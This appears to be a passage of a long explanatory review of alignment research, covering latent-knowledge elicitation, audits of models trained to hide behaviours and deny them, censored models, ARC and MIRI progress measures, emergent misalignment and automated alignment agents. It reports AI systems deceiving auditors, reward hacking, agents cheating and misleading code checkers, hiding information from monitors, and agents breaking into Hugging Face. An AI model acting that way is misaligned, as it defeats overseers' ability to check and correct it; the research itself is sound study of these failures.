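By 2025 researchers had better methods than CCS. One labels a whole dataset by searching for answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets it did as well as training on correct labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that such results depended on convenient data. They changed the questions rather than planting anything in the models. They tested probes, a relative of the labelling method that needs less compute, and *easy-to-hard* methods, which train on easy questions with known answers in the hope of generalizing to hard ones.

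In the first challenge, the data had a feature more prominent than truth. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers marked one at random. When the mark was a statement that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another dataset, each statement by a public figure had a label for accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate, all but one group of methods gave answers that matched the political label better than the accuracy label.

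The second challenge was lopsided data. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to train on. When 99% or 100% of the training commands were safe, only one method got an AUROC above 0.75 at telling malicious commands from safe ones. It had learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, with no commands in its training data, and it scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Lopsided data did not always hurt, though. Some probes trained only on incorrect maths solutions did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers.

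The third challenge mixed the maths problems with political claims that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Several methods graded the maths accurately, but all of them were roughly as confident about the politics as about the maths. Combining several probes, or unlabelled data with easy labelled questions, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three challenges.

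Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school maths with political opinions is unrealistic and that they left out some kinds of method. They also did not test a model that tries to interfere with the method. Their discouraging results therefore come from a fairly mild setting, where the only obstacle was that something other than truth was easier to find.

### Secrets that researchers planted

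Another line of work starts with a model that denies knowing something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another obeys an instruction written in a simple code and refuses to reveal the instruction. The third answers questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, gets one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction, and the researchers measure how much each elicitation method improves its guesses.

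The most effective method was to write the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having it write the user's next message also worked well. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender (where guessing would be right half the time). They mostly failed for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

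Methods that read the model's activations helped less. When asked directly for the secret, the model can refuse without using it, so the secret may not be represented in its activations. The vault's predictor, however, had to represent the tampering to predict the video, so its activations would contain that information.

In an earlier draft, the same methods had looked much better on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the model only on conversations related to its secret, which left strong traces of the word throughout its activations. The advantage disappeared when they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, so the way a secret is planted can make it easy to find.

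### Auditing for hidden behaviours

An auditor of a real system would not know what kind of secret to look for. In 2025 a team at Anthropic had four groups of people audit a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. But people who know the answer can't repeat the test on the same model. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, used an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one.

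Researchers gave a large language model one of 14 behaviours, such as always deferring to the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or praising the work of Anthropic researchers but judging everyone else's normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on invented documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the confessions and used two kinds of further training to prevent such admissions. Combining the behaviours with the two planting methods and two kinds of further training produced 56 models.

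The investigating agent can chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
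| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor starts, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the second AI, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could continue raw text, it never did. The honesty method made things worse because the altered models confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

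The agent did not always guess correctly, even with good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the network pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

The models that learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing were the hardest to audit. Across all the tools, the agent found their behaviours only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group, so someone who tested it only on that group might have thought auditing was nearly solved. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by a short period of extra training may be easier to find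 than ones that arise more gradually. The agent was also a small model, and a better one might use the same tools more effectively.

### Concealment that nobody planted for the test

Some Chinese companies train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used this censorship as a naturally occurring test. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. For each question they collected true facts from an uncensored model, over 1,500 in all, and had another model check them. They counted how many of these facts a censored model stated, left out or contradicted.

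One small model revealed 26% of the facts about sensitive subjects over ten attempts at each question. After training on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73%. Those examples never mentioned the sensitive subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. Two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. One was to fill the prompt with other questions and answers. The other was to drop the usual chat format and ask the model to continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one.

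No method got rid of all the false answers. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked well on two of the planted secrets, gave less honest answers than asking the model directly. Some methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since ordinary chat examples also helped.

Casademunt and colleagues also showed a censored model its own answers as though another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. The censored model judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. This is good evidence that it can tell truth from falsehood on these subjects, even when it gives false answers.

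### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Under Christiano's worst-case standard, one clear failure rules a method out, and the "Banana" experiment showed such a failure for CCS. Burns and colleagues had never claimed that CCS would work in every case. They described ELK as a "worst-case theoretical problem" and their own work as progress on current models.

A failure counts against a method only if the model had the knowledge the method was meant to elicit, since Christiano does not allow failure stories that depend on a weak model. For example, the easy-to-hard method scored 0.67 on malicious commands, but another method had reached 0.75 on the same small model with balanced data, so the model had more knowledge than the easy-to-hard method recovered. The model may not have had the knowledge needed to score above 0.75. Researchers therefore also report how well a probe can do when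 given the correct answers.

A successful experiment shows only that a method works on the models and questions tested. The tester also has to know the answers already, because, as Mallen and colleagues point out, nobody could score the results if experts could not answer the questions either. Researchers work around this by hiding the answers from the method and using them only for scoring. This can expose a method that repeats the beliefs of a badly informed person such as Bob. But a method that repeated the beliefs of the best-informed tester would get a perfect score, because those beliefs are used as the correct answers.

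When a censored model continues the "Unbiased AI" document, it may be reporting what it takes to be true, or it may be imitating what a well-informed foreign journalist would write. The two give the same answer on all 90 questions. They would differ only if the model knew something that the journalist did not, and no one could have put that on the list of facts. So none of the successes described here rules out the human simulator. The vault's owners had the same problem with the thief's perfect fake, which they could not label.

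Canavan and colleagues warn that people might use such methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that no human would notice, and that a bad method could then fail silently until something went catastrophically wrong. A silent failure is not a correctable try because nobody knows it has happened.

Theorists who share Demski's doubt that such results carry over to much more capable systems have a further reason to discount the successes. Casademunt and colleagues partly answer this doubt, since the same two methods also worked on models far more capable than the ones they had started with. But the larger models were hiding the same well-documented facts, and they had no knowledge of subjects such as Tiananmen Square that the people asking lacked.

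## How the programmes have judged their own progress

Researchers who doubt that lessons from today's models will carry over need some other sign that their work is going well. Each programme has publicly described, at least in part, what it would count as progress. Later events show how useful those descriptions were to outsiders such as funders and students choosing what to work on. A good measure of progress would let outsiders see that a programme was failing, ideally before its members announced it.

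### The ELK prize contest

In January 2022, soon after publishing the ELK report, ARC invited the public to play the builder. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would need a new one to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle that one too.

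Entrants did well by this standard. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent in 30 proposals, and that ARC paid eight of them $70,000 in total. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a final count of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000.

ARC thought the prize-winning proposals got past every counterexample on its list, and then described new ones for the main families of proposals. One idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, and to penalise each reporter for how much it differed from the one before. The first predictor would be so simple that honest answers were the easiest to learn. Suppose a human simulator takes 10 million parameters, and adapting an honest reporter to the next predictor takes 1 million.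 At each step, staying honest takes fewer parameters than switching. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that begins to use a second, very different method of predicting the world, at first only slightly. An honest reporter then needs a whole new translation for that method. If the translation takes 50 million parameters, training will favour a reporter that simulates a person whenever the predictor uses the new method.

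Another winning proposal was based on a case in which a thief puts a screen in front of the camera. The owners notice if the screen takes a second to go up, but not if it goes up between two frames of the video. When the screen goes from just slow enough to notice to just too fast, the direct translator's answers hardly change, while the human simulator's answers flip. The proposal therefore penalised a reporter for changing its answers sharply when the predictor's internal state changed only a little. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes its internal state very little but can completely change the facts it describes, so the proposal would penalise the direct translator for correctly changing its answers.

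The most popular approach was to reward a reporter if a second AI system could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. ARC easily beat the simplest version, because the reporter could pass on information through its choice of words. Entries that proposed it earned only an honourable mention. Better versions restricted the wording and checked that the answers were consistent. ARC beat them by imagining a reporter that hides information in details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

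ARC had a rough way to rank proposals. An entry earned a prize if breaking it required an extra pessimistic assumption about the world. This test can show that one proposal is harder to break than another, but not how close either is to working, because nobody knows how many more such assumptions a breaker could find. Success would have been much easier to recognise than partial progress. If a person could look at two trained reporters and tell which was the direct translator, ELK would be more or less solved.

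The ranking also depended on the judges. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. It also found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. ARC may have already covered most of the plausible approaches, or reading the same report, with the same examples, may have led entrants to similar ideas.

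ARC also aimed to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and its results there are easier to see. Jacob Hilton, one of the prize-winners, is now ARC's vice president of research. Another, Vikrant Varma, later co-wrote the Google paper showing that contrast-consistent search can pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano counted two outcomes as victories, either a strategy that no one had managed to break or a general account of why alignment could be impossible. ARC has announced neither for ELK, but Christiano set no date for them, so an outsider could not say the work was late.

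He expected one or the other because, he wrote, researchers in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often either solve a problem or develop a clear picture of why they can't. He conceded that alignment differs because its statement is "incredibly imprecise". He also checked himself by asking whether each intermediate problem still felt as though it should obviously be solvable, which nobody else can judge for him. He did not think this had led him into a dead end yet.

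### MIRI and deconfusion

MIRI judged its research by how much confusion it removed. In MIRI's *2018 update*, Soares described deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled by what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. By twenty, he could think about infinity coherently because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

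Soares concluded that one person can pass deconfusion to another. Outsiders can therefore check whether MIRI's concepts have helped anyone else think more clearly. MIRI's published work does reasonably well on this test. Thornley, Nayebi and others have built on its definition of the shutdown problem, and anyone with the training can check the proofs about logical induction. Soares claimed only that logical induction gives "at least a clue" about how people reason with probabilities in mathematics.

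The same update described a line of research that MIRI had begun the year before. Its researchers would write software to test their intuitions and look for a replacement for gradient descent that people could understand and align more easily. Soares did not expect the replacement to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency, but he thought this work gave researchers clearer signs of where to go next than agent foundations did. Nobody involved expected the work to come to an end soon, and some hoped it would eventually lead to ways to work on the entire list of basic alignment problems.

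Outsiders had little way to check this. Soares wrote that people would have to judge the deconfusion mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He wrote that MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but did not name the feats there. MIRI had also decided to keep its research private by default, so outsiders could not examine the arguments either.

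MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year" and reported that research had "continued apace". It also predicted that MIRI would most likely hire six to eight people by the end of 2019. An outsider could have checked the hiring prediction a few months later, but not the claim about research.

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that it had made limited progress on the new line of work, and its research leaders began to look for something more promising. MIRI deserves credit for reporting this, since the work was private and nobody outside could have forced it to disclose the result. But outsiders learned of the disappointment only then, after two years of hearing only encouraging news.

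The later change was larger. Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and with the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* the institute turned to policy and public outreach. It no longer has an agent foundations team. One reader of the update welcomed the change, agreeing that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem fast enough. Someone else who followed MIRI was surprised to hear that the research had failed, having thought that MIRI was still working on human values, with logical induction and decision theory as technical groundwork.

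None of this means that MIRI's theorems were wrong. MIRI aimed to resolve enough confusion before AI could cause a catastrophe, so it could fall short simply because AI advanced faster, even if the research went well. Outsiders could see how fast AI was advancing, but they had no measure of how much confusion remained, so they could not tell whether MIRI was a few years behind or hopelessly far behind.

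### A guarantee that outsiders can catch out

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public test of the ideas behind guaranteed safety research. The agency committed £59 million to it. The original plan was for AI systems to help run things like power grids with a proven limit on the risk.

An outsider could catch a false claim of this kind without understanding the proof. Suppose engineers prove that a system fails at most once in a million runs, and it fails within the first thousand. If the bound were correct, the chance of this would be at most about one in a thousand, so the model behind the proof is very probably wrong. Confirming the bound is much harder because it would take millions of runs without a failure.

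This test can begin only when someone publishes a bound for a real system. Until then, a lack of demonstrations could mean that the approach cannot work or that it needs more time. Dalrymple and colleagues' levels don't settle this, because they don't measure how close anyone is to building such a system.

The annual competition for verifying neural networks gives outsiders a regular public score, so anyone could see if the tools stopped improving. However, the competition covers proofs about networks, which Ammann's version of guaranteed safe AI does not need. The tools could therefore do badly without harming her approach, and even very good tools might not give anyone a sound model of a power grid.

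### ARC finds a benchmark

ARC turned from ELK to heuristic arguments in 2022 and worked on them for about three years before it introduced the matching sampling principle in 2025. ARC admitted that until then it "had no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". It can now judge a method by comparing it with random sampling, either by a proof or by running both.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of a two-week visit, gives an outsider's view of this change. The physicist had known ARC's work only through ELK, which made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models, and was struck by how concrete the problems at ARC were. Researchers spent their days arguing at a whiteboard about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. The account compares ARC's aim to that of bridge builders, who need numbers and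 physical reasons to believe a bridge will stand, not just a record of few collapses.

The benchmark lets ARC list which cases it has solved and which it has not. In 2025 ARC believed it had an algorithm for wide random networks, but it had only a sketch of the proof. Wu and colleagues published a full proof the following year. The open cases included random recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly. These networks can in theory carry out any computation, so ARC thought that solving them might be major progress towards the whole principle. Outsiders can therefore watch for a result that ARC named in advance.

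Progress has been slower on trained networks. In 2025 ARC had only partly solved the problem of the two-layer networks, which it had split into two steps. The first was to summarise the network in a set of tables, which an explanation could supply. The second was to sum an infinite series built from those tables, and ARC had only part of a method for that. It also said that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

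Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, warned that continued failure on simple structured examples would be a red flag, but he didn't list the examples or say how long the failure would have to continue. People who accept his warning could therefore disagree about whether its condition has been met.

The public contest that ARC and AIcrowd launched in 2026 is a stricter test, since ARC does not control who enters or what they try. AIcrowd publicly announced that variations of sampling tended to do best on the 32-layer networks of Phase 1. It changed the shape of the networks for Phase 2, so finding out whether ARC's methods have improved on deep networks will require going back to the Phase 1 task.

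Sampling is also a benchmark for only part of ARC's plan. ARC could beat sampling on every network it tried and still have no way to deal with real-world data and no definition of the behaviour developers should aim for. Winer expects it to be years before ARC can test its techniques for defining that behaviour.

### Christiano's odds in 2021 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. In 2026, when he returned to ARC as executive director, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The two estimates are about different events, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean he became less confident.

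The earlier estimate covered any strategy that looked sound on paper, whatever its method and however long it took to find. Christiano expected that a great deal of practical work would still follow. The later estimate covers only ARC's plan and has a deadline. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data. The explanations would also have to support accurate answers to questions that sampling cannot answer.

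Someone could hold both views at the same time. For example, a person might see a 40% chance of finding a strategy that looks sound on paper, a 50% chance that it would then work on real models, and a 50% chance that all this would happen in time. That person would put the chance of full success at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. The published figures therefore don't show whether Christiano has become more or less hopeful.

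He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds to the second bet, that finding an explanation is not too much harder than finding the phenomenon. He also estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Nobody can check that estimate, because it compares the world with one in which ARC did something else.

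The second bet is easier to check because it concerns how compute requirements grow. Suppose researchers train three networks using 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. If explaining them takes 2, 20 and 200 units, explanation always takes twice as much compute as training, which fits the bet. If it takes 2, 60 and 1,800 units, the ratio rises from two to eighteen. On that trend, ARC could explain small networks but never catch up with large ones.

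Christiano calls ARC's plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". He thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by some time in 2027. This is the closest any of these programmes has come to setting a deadline for failure.

A year without bad news would still not be strong evidence of success. If, for illustration, a failing plan has a 40% chance of showing it within a year, his 10% chance of success would rise to about 16% after a year with no sign of failure. Out of 1,000 such plans, 100 would succeed and 900 would fail. The year would expose 360 of the failing plans, leaving 540 alongside the 100 successful ones.

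### What an outsider could have seen

| Programme | What would count as progress | What an outsider could see of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ELK contest | A strategy that handles every known counterexample | That each proposal broke, but not how far away a working one was |
| MIRI's private research, from 2017 | Less confusion about basic concepts | Almost nothing until MIRI reported it |
| Guaranteed safety | A proven bound on the risk of a real system | A false bound, once somebody had published one |
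| ARC since 2025 | Estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same cost | A loss to sampling on a particular kind of network |

ARC's present measure is the best of these for an outsider, and the Phase 1 result shows that it can produce results unfavourable to ARC. The measures that came closest to alignment itself were the hardest to interpret. A strategy for ELK that nobody could break would bear directly on whether people can trust a powerful model. ARC made its progress easier to measure partly by choosing a target much further from that question, the average output of a random network.

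ARC could, with little effort, make Winer's warning useful to outsiders by publishing a short list of structured examples and a date by which it expects to have solved them. Keeping the 32-layer task open as a standing benchmark would also help. The next scheduled evidence is the result of Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026 and again concerns untrained networks.

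## What is lost without empirical feedback, and how researchers weigh the loss

Working mostly on paper lets researchers prepare for a system that nobody can safely test. But they lose surprising experimental results, the correction of mistaken assumptions, methods that companies can use now, and goals that many people can work towards. Some researchers think this is far too much to give up, and even Christiano would put most of the field's effort elsewhere.

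### Surprises and mistaken assumptions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, even when the subject had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this finding surprising. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary of a later paper on the effect, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

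The effect disappeared when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security, so the code alone does not explain it. Nobody yet knows how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call for a science of alignment that can predict such effects in their later paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

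A breaker could have described a scenario in which a small amount of bad training data corrupts a model's behaviour in general. But breakers describe many scenarios, and only an experiment could show that this one happens in an existing model and that a change of context prevents it. Christiano could reply that he doesn't need to know which scenarios happen, because a worst-case method has to work in any of them. That is a good reply once someone has such a method, but until then, developers who retrain models every few weeks need to know which scenarios to worry about.

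Experiments can also show researchers that a favoured tool does not work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the insides of neural networks, tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. These tools split a network's activations into many separate concepts. The team got negative results and gave the tools a lower priority. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's annual survey of the field, links to the team's report.

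Theorists can correct some mistakes without experiments. Christiano abandoned one of his failure stories when he saw that no computer could simulate itself atom by atom. But a proof cannot show whether trained networks fit its definitions, and critics doubt that they fit the ones used in agent foundations.

### Methods that developers can use now

Some researchers have moved towards work that produces results sooner. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry (2025) on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website describes researchers who apply simple tools such as probes to concrete problems, like detecting a model's hidden goals, and judge the tools by how well they do on test tasks. These researchers give up on explaining a network completely, which is ARC's goal.

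The large AI companies have the strongest reason to want such tools, since they already sell models that misbehave. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the company's two lines of defence against misalignment. Better training and supervision should help to build an aligned model, while monitoring and limits on access should reduce the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The second defence matters a great deal to the case for iteration, because it could keep a failure of training correctable. If monitoring catches a misaligned model before it does much damage, developers can retrain it and try again.

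Arb Research lists the assumptions people must make to rely on this sort of iteration. Progress has to be fairly smooth, and dangerous abilities have to be harder to produce than alignment. Models must also find it hard to deceive people the first time they try, and training a model to do what people want must also stop it from doing what they don't want. If these assumptions hold, developers will see small failures before large ones and can learn from each. The list has a sceptical tone, so people who train models might not accept all of it, but it shows where the disagreement lies.

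### Where the people work

A measurable goal lets a new researcher start work without first agreeing on what "agent" or "knowledge" means. Arb Research estimates how many full-time staff work on each research agenda and labels each by how hard a version of the alignment problem it targets. "Average case", the mildest label in the entries, seems to mean a world where a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning and deception is hard. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, can deceive people on the first attempt and hide messages in their output.

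| Agenda | Target | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting a model by optimising its outputs) | Average case | Over 500 |
| Filters and monitors for deployed models | Average case | Over 100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | Worst case | 100–200 |
| Control (getting useful work from models that may be hostile) | Worst case | 5–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge from language models | Worst case | 20–40 |
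| Guaranteed safe AI | Worst case | 10–100 |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | Worst case | 1–10 |
| Wentworth's work on concepts, theory of shutdown and power-seeking, and trust between an agent and its successors | Worst case | 1–10 each |
| Kosoy's learning theory | Worst case | 3 |
| Other agent foundations | Worst case | No estimate |

The last five rows cover most of the theoretical work on ARC's plan, agent foundations and guaranteed safety. Their estimates total 17 to 143 people, so at least three times as many people work on iterative alignment, and perhaps thirty times.

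These figures are rough. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter complained that one entry listed three papers under invented titles and a critique that did not exist. The reviewers also admit they mostly capture work on problems people can already write papers about, so the count probably misses more theorists than experimenters.

The table also shows that researchers can aim at the worst case without giving up experiments. People who reverse-engineer networks or work on control can test their methods on real models. For example, a control researcher can have one model try to sabotage a task and measure how often the safeguards catch it. The theorists give up that kind of check partly because they want methods that will still work on models too capable for anyone to test this way.

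### Automating the measurable part

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, and they need a measurable goal even more than people do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The study used ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that an advantage of such tasks is that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. They contrasted these tasks with ones that are hard to supervise, such as ELK.

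For each fault, five agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a way of training a small open model to remove the fault.
2. Another AI system read the agent's code and rejected it if it used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
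4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

A method's score on each benchmark is the percentage of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore gets zero overall, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

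| Fault | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how people measure success | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Obeying disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Flattery | 26% |

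The best methods also helped on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so the researchers needed several different measures of the same fault. The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. With every winning method, the model scored lower on following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, but the test was too small to tell these drops from chance.

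Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. In another test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. An agent costs about $4 an hour, and the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work, though this excludes the cost of the graphics chips.

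The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent submitted the same model again, hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents copied the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the system that checked their code. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that cared more about its score might tamper with the scoring itself.

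Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test covering all ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is some evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but it covers only faults that people already knew how to measure, and the two models were close in ability.

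Automation like this could widen the gap between measurable and unmeasurable research. Suppose making a powerful system safe takes ten years of work, and agents can check only half of it by benchmark. If they do that half ten times faster, the total falls to 5.5 years, and speeding up that half further can't bring the total below five. Research on making AI more capable, which mostly has clear measures of success, might go ten times faster throughout. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry: they expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

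Theoretical work can benefit from automation too if the results are easy to check. A proof checker can verify an AI system's proof of a theorem about shutdown, and ARC can compare a new estimation algorithm with sampling. ARC already uses AI heavily in its research and is hiring someone to automate more of it. AI agents would help much less with deciding whether a definition of "agent" is right, or whether a breaker's story is specific enough to count. Christiano expects that AI's work on such questions may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, which would leave people as the bottleneck.

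### Christiano and Alfour on feedback loops

Christiano has also argued that experiments are valuable. In a written discussion in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture told him that alignment is hard largely because researchers get so little feedback. Alfour said that concepts such as corrigibility are too big and abstract to break into testable parts, and that people are bad at agreeing about abstract things. He also expected models to start representing information in new ways once they acted in the real world. For example, a model might keep notes on the internet, where tools that examine its weights could not find them.

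Christiano replied that most plausible approaches to alignment offer much better feedback than this. If a method requires researchers to understand a model's internals, they can test their understanding on models that are not yet dangerous. If they fear that a model will learn to hide its reasoning from their tools, they can train a weak model to do so and study it. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it, before it became catastrophic. He also gave better than even odds that they could study deceptive models in advance, if such models are a problem at all.

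Their disagreement was mainly about timing. Alfour described a planning system supervised by people with AI help, who can judge plans that reach a day ahead. The system learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, and the supervisors approve it. Christiano objected that Alfour hadn't explained how the system gained its new ability. In Christiano's scheme, the planner and the AI that helps the supervisors are parts of one network and learn from the same data, so whatever improves the planner should also improve the supervisors. Alfour expected the important changes to come too late for anyone to study them, and to cause the catastrophe.

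Christiano granted two real obstacles: deceptive misalignment might never appear in a laboratory, and laboratory failures alarm people less than failures in the real world.

### If existing methods fail together

By August 2026, when he returned to ARC, Christiano still thought that experiments would reveal many failures, but he was not confident that people would learn from those failures what to do next. These views are compatible because a researcher may be able to measure exactly how often a model cheats and still not know how to train one that is not inclined to cheat.

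He worries that the main lines of current work could all stop working. These include monitoring as well as the correlated bets on how models generalise. People who work on monitoring generally expect it to break down at some point, when humans can't recognise a malicious action even after someone points it out. Many different monitoring methods could reach that point at about the same time. Developers with better tests for misalignment might then learn that they had a problem but have no good way to respond.

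He puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. This is close to his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, but he calls the match partly a coincidence. Methods that work in principle could still fail because people apply them badly, and people might find a new approach after the old ones fail. He expects efforts to slow AI down to gain months or years, most of which people would spend dealing with immediate threats, so he wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as they can beforehand.

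The same estimate implies a 70–80% chance that existing methods do not break down, in which case careful use of them matters more than a new theory. Christiano accepts this, and thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, when he wrote about looking for new alignment methods. He now thinks building that understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with only "a bit of effort" spent on the most promising new methods, including ARC's.

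Christiano hopes ARC's work will cut takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%, or by 0.4 percentage points. A cut of about that size would result if success halved the risk and ARC's present work raised the chance of success from 6% to its published estimate of 10% (0.04 × 0.5 × 20% = 0.4 points). Christiano does not give the 6% or the halving, and he also counts some smaller benefits.

A 2% reduction would be a large contribution from a very small group. If 50 independent projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, they would reduce it from 20% to about 7%. This calculation depends on the projects being independent, which also helps explain why Christiano values ARC's plan. A project that is unlikely to succeed is worth more if it would fail for different reasons from the field's other projects.

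### When agents broke out of their tests

Christiano uses a July 2026 incident to explain why he expects to learn little from watching methods fail. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. He thinks that nothing conceptually surprising has to happen to get from a model that does this for a reward to one that tries to take over the US government. The same kind of behaviour only has to come from a smarter model.

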